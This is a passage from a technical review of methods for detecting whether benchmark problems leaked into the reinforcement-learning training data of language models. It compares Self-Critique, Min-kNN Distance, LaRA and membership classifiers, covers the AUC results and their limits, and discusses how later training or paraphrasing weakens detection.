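To test detectors on known cases, Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA. They planted 15 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 and 15 of the 30 from AIME 2025 in a reinforcement-learning set of about 46,000 mathematics problems, each of them twice. The other 30 served as unseen problems. They also planted 50 items in each of two sets of generated logic puzzles, Knights & Knaves and SAT, which pretraining could not have contained. The table gives the AUC of Self-Critique, with that of perplexity in brackets:

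| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights & Knaves | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.72 (0.51) | 0.72 (0.56) | 0.66 (0.47) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.67 (0.53) | 0.61 (0.41) | 0.63 (0.54) | 0.67 (0.64) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.76 (0.59) | 0.72 (0.55) | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | – | – | 0.61 (0.47) | 0.62 (0.53) |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 30%" is a relative gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the method's average AUC was 0.74 and the best competing method's was 0.57. The AIME results barely rule out guessing, because with 15 problems in each group, the 95% margin on an AUC of 0.72 is about 0.18. The puzzle sets are larger, and the paper reports an interval of 0.56 to 0.76 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SAT.

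Self-Critique works worst on the oldest public benchmarks, whose items may also have leaked into pretraining. Tao and colleagues added half of the GSM8K test set to the training data of a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Self-Critique reached an AUC of 0.59 over the whole test set. It reached 0.88 on the tenth of the problems with the weakest signs of an earlier leak, compared with 0.54 on a random tenth.

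### A retest and a rival method

Another team could not reproduce Self-Critique's advantage. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight trained models, including two with 32 billion parameters, and found an average AUC of 0.51. For four of the eight, the team followed the RL-MIA setup, using the same starting models and puzzles but training its own copies. Self-Critique scored between 0.43 and 0.54 on these four, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 in the original paper. Differences in training may explain some of the gap, but a detector that depends on such details is hard to rely on.

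Zhang and colleagues propose Min-kNN Distance, a method that needs only the text of the answers. They sample 32 answers to a task and measure each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour, which is the number of character or word edits needed to turn one into the other, relative to length. The score is the average of the ten smallest distances, and a low score suggests that the model was trained on the task. The method had an average AUC of 0.70.

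For four of the eight models, however, the seen problems came from the models' training sets and the unseen ones from AIME and other difficult collections, so a detector could score well by telling easy problems from hard ones. Perplexity, which should fail after reinforcement learning, reached 0.61 to 0.72 on these four models but only 0.44 to 0.59 on the four with matched puzzles. Min-kNN Distance averaged 0.72 on the first group and 0.68 on the second, so most of its performance does not seem to depend on the difference in difficulty. None of the studies discussed here includes a test of the method by another team.

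Rewording the training problems barely changed the method's AUC, which went from 0.72 to 0.71. This helps in finding semantic duplicates, but it also means that a positive result does not show that the model was trained on the test item itself. The method also detected problems that a model had encountered only in training to imitate another model's answers (AUC 0.76), so it cannot identify the stage at which the exposure happened.

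### Reading the model's layers

If the weights are public, an outsider can look inside the model. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, start from the idea that a memorised task should leave an unusual pattern in the model's layers. Another language model writes several questions similar to the task, blanks out key information in all of them, and rewords the blanked versions. LaRA then takes three measurements in every layer:

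- how far the model's internal representation moves when the information disappears, compared with the similar questions;
- how closely the direction of that movement matches the direction for the similar questions;
- how much the representation varies when only the wording changes.

Contaminated tasks should show larger movements, a more uniform direction and less variation. LaRA scales each measurement by its typical values on tasks known to be clean, then averages over all layers.

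Gwak and colleagues tested three public models, each with 30 problems from its own reinforcement-learning data and 30 from AIME 2026:

| Model | LaRA, AUC | Seen problems found at 5% false alarms | Self-Critique, AUC | Perplexity, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2 PRIME | 0.63 | 19% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| LIMR | 0.80 | 46% | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero | 0.54 | 4% | 0.42 | 0.49 |

No method did well on all three models. With 30 unseen problems, a false-alarm rate of 5% means one or two problems, so the middle column could easily change if the test were repeated.

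The groups also differed before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model behind both Eurus-2 PRIME and LIMR, solved 8 of the 30 Eurus training problems at least once in five attempts but only 1 of the 30 from AIME 2026. Gwak and colleagues therefore gave the models additional training and ran a further check with logic puzzles from a single source. LaRA's AUC was 0.62 to 0.72 for Eurus-2 PRIME and 0.78 to 0.82 for LIMR, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the LIMR result.

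### Comparing with the model before training

An outsider who has both the trained model and the starting model can look for overlap by comparing the two. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample eight answers per task from each model. They compare how often the answers are correct and how probable the trained model's answers are under each model. A classifier combines these measurements to predict whether a task was used in training, after learning from tasks for which this is known. On Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84.

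These conditions favour detection because the classifier learned from the same kind of problems it was tested on, and a full training run made 60 passes over the data. Early in training, when the model behaved similarly on seen and unseen problems, detection was close to chance.

The AUC was also much lower for problems that the model always solved both before and after training (0.49 to 0.55) than for those on which its success rate left room for change (0.77 to 0.94). Problems that the model always solves provide no training signal, so they leave almost no trace. This is a serious limitation for auditing unauthorised use of data. It matters less for checking a gain, because a problem that the starting model always solves cannot contribute to one.

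Most false alarms came from easy problems on which an already good model had become more reliable. Generalisation can therefore look like contamination, because a model that improves on unseen tasks behaves as if it had been trained on them.

### Can later training hide the traces?

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang and colleagues also took the Qwen model they had fine-tuned on half of six benchmarks and trained it further with GRPO on clean problems. This weakened the best detectors. The average AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.61 for Min-K% and from 0.89 to 0.80 for LiRA, the strongest detector, which compares the model with a reference model. After 156 steps, several detectors performed close to chance.

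Much of the contaminated model's unfair advantage remained after GRPO on clean problems. It averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model with clean data throughout. The paper reports a remaining inflation of 7.1 points, but its baseline is a clean model without GRPO. With GRPO applied to both models or to neither, the inflation fell from 8.8 points before GRPO to 5.0 after.

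More fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the traces of overlap, so simple forgetting does not explain why they fade after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues attribute the fading to GRPO's clipping rule. The AUC of a detector based on average loss fell by 14 points with clipping and by 2 without it. Some runs collapsed early, and for those the team used the last checkpoint before the collapse, so the models compared may have had different amounts of training.

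Overlap can be hard to detect even without reinforcement learning. When the team fine-tuned existing reasoning models on the leaked questions as a last step, one 14-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 59.8% to 69.2%, yet no detector averaged more than 0.66. The models had also become more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark, which removed the difference in confidence that the detectors rely on.

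Developers can also disguise the output by having another model paraphrase it. When Liu and colleagues did this, the AUC for one of their models fell from 0.83 to 0.67. An auditor with the weights can avoid the paraphrasing by generating the answers directly.

### From a flagged task to an inflated score

None of these detectors is accurate enough to establish that a particular task was in the training data. Suppose that 10 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark were. At its best, LaRA flags 46% of seen tasks and 5% of unseen ones, so it would flag about five of each. At its detection rate for Eurus-2 PRIME, about seven in ten flagged tasks would be unseen.

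Testing groups of tasks is more promising. If 50 suspect tasks and 50 clean ones did not differ, the AUC would rarely exceed 0.61 by chance, so an AUC of 0.70 would be good evidence of a difference. However, the clean tasks have to match the suspect ones in difficulty and style. A newer benchmark version is an obvious source of clean tasks but often a poor match, because its makers may have built it to be harder. Running the detector on the starting model helps to expose a mismatch, because it should find no difference there if the groups match. Dai and colleagues also used a control based only on the text of the items, not on the model. If such a control can separate the groups, the detector may be responding to the same differences in the text.

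There is hardly any evidence on whether overlap can be detected for agentic benchmarks. All the experiments that planted tasks in reinforcement-learning data used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues reached an AUC of about 0.70 on a dataset of tool calls, and Min-kNN Distance reached 0.69 on programming problems, compared with 0.80 on mathematics for the same model. Neither result covers long command-line sessions. Collecting 32 answers to each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 would take 2,112 attempts of up to eight hours each, and the recorded sessions would contain the computer's output as well as the model's text.

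Even a correct detection does not show that exposure raised the score. In the experiments described earlier, a short round of reinforcement learning on test questions often helped little more than the same training on other questions. Comparing gains on flagged and unflagged tasks would not show that exposure raised the score either. The method of Liu and colleagues treats improvement on a task as evidence that the model practised it, so flagged tasks will show larger gains even if every flag is wrong. Self-Critique and Min-kNN Distance may be biased in the same way, though less strongly, because a model that has learned to solve a task reliably is also likely to solve it in much the same way each time.
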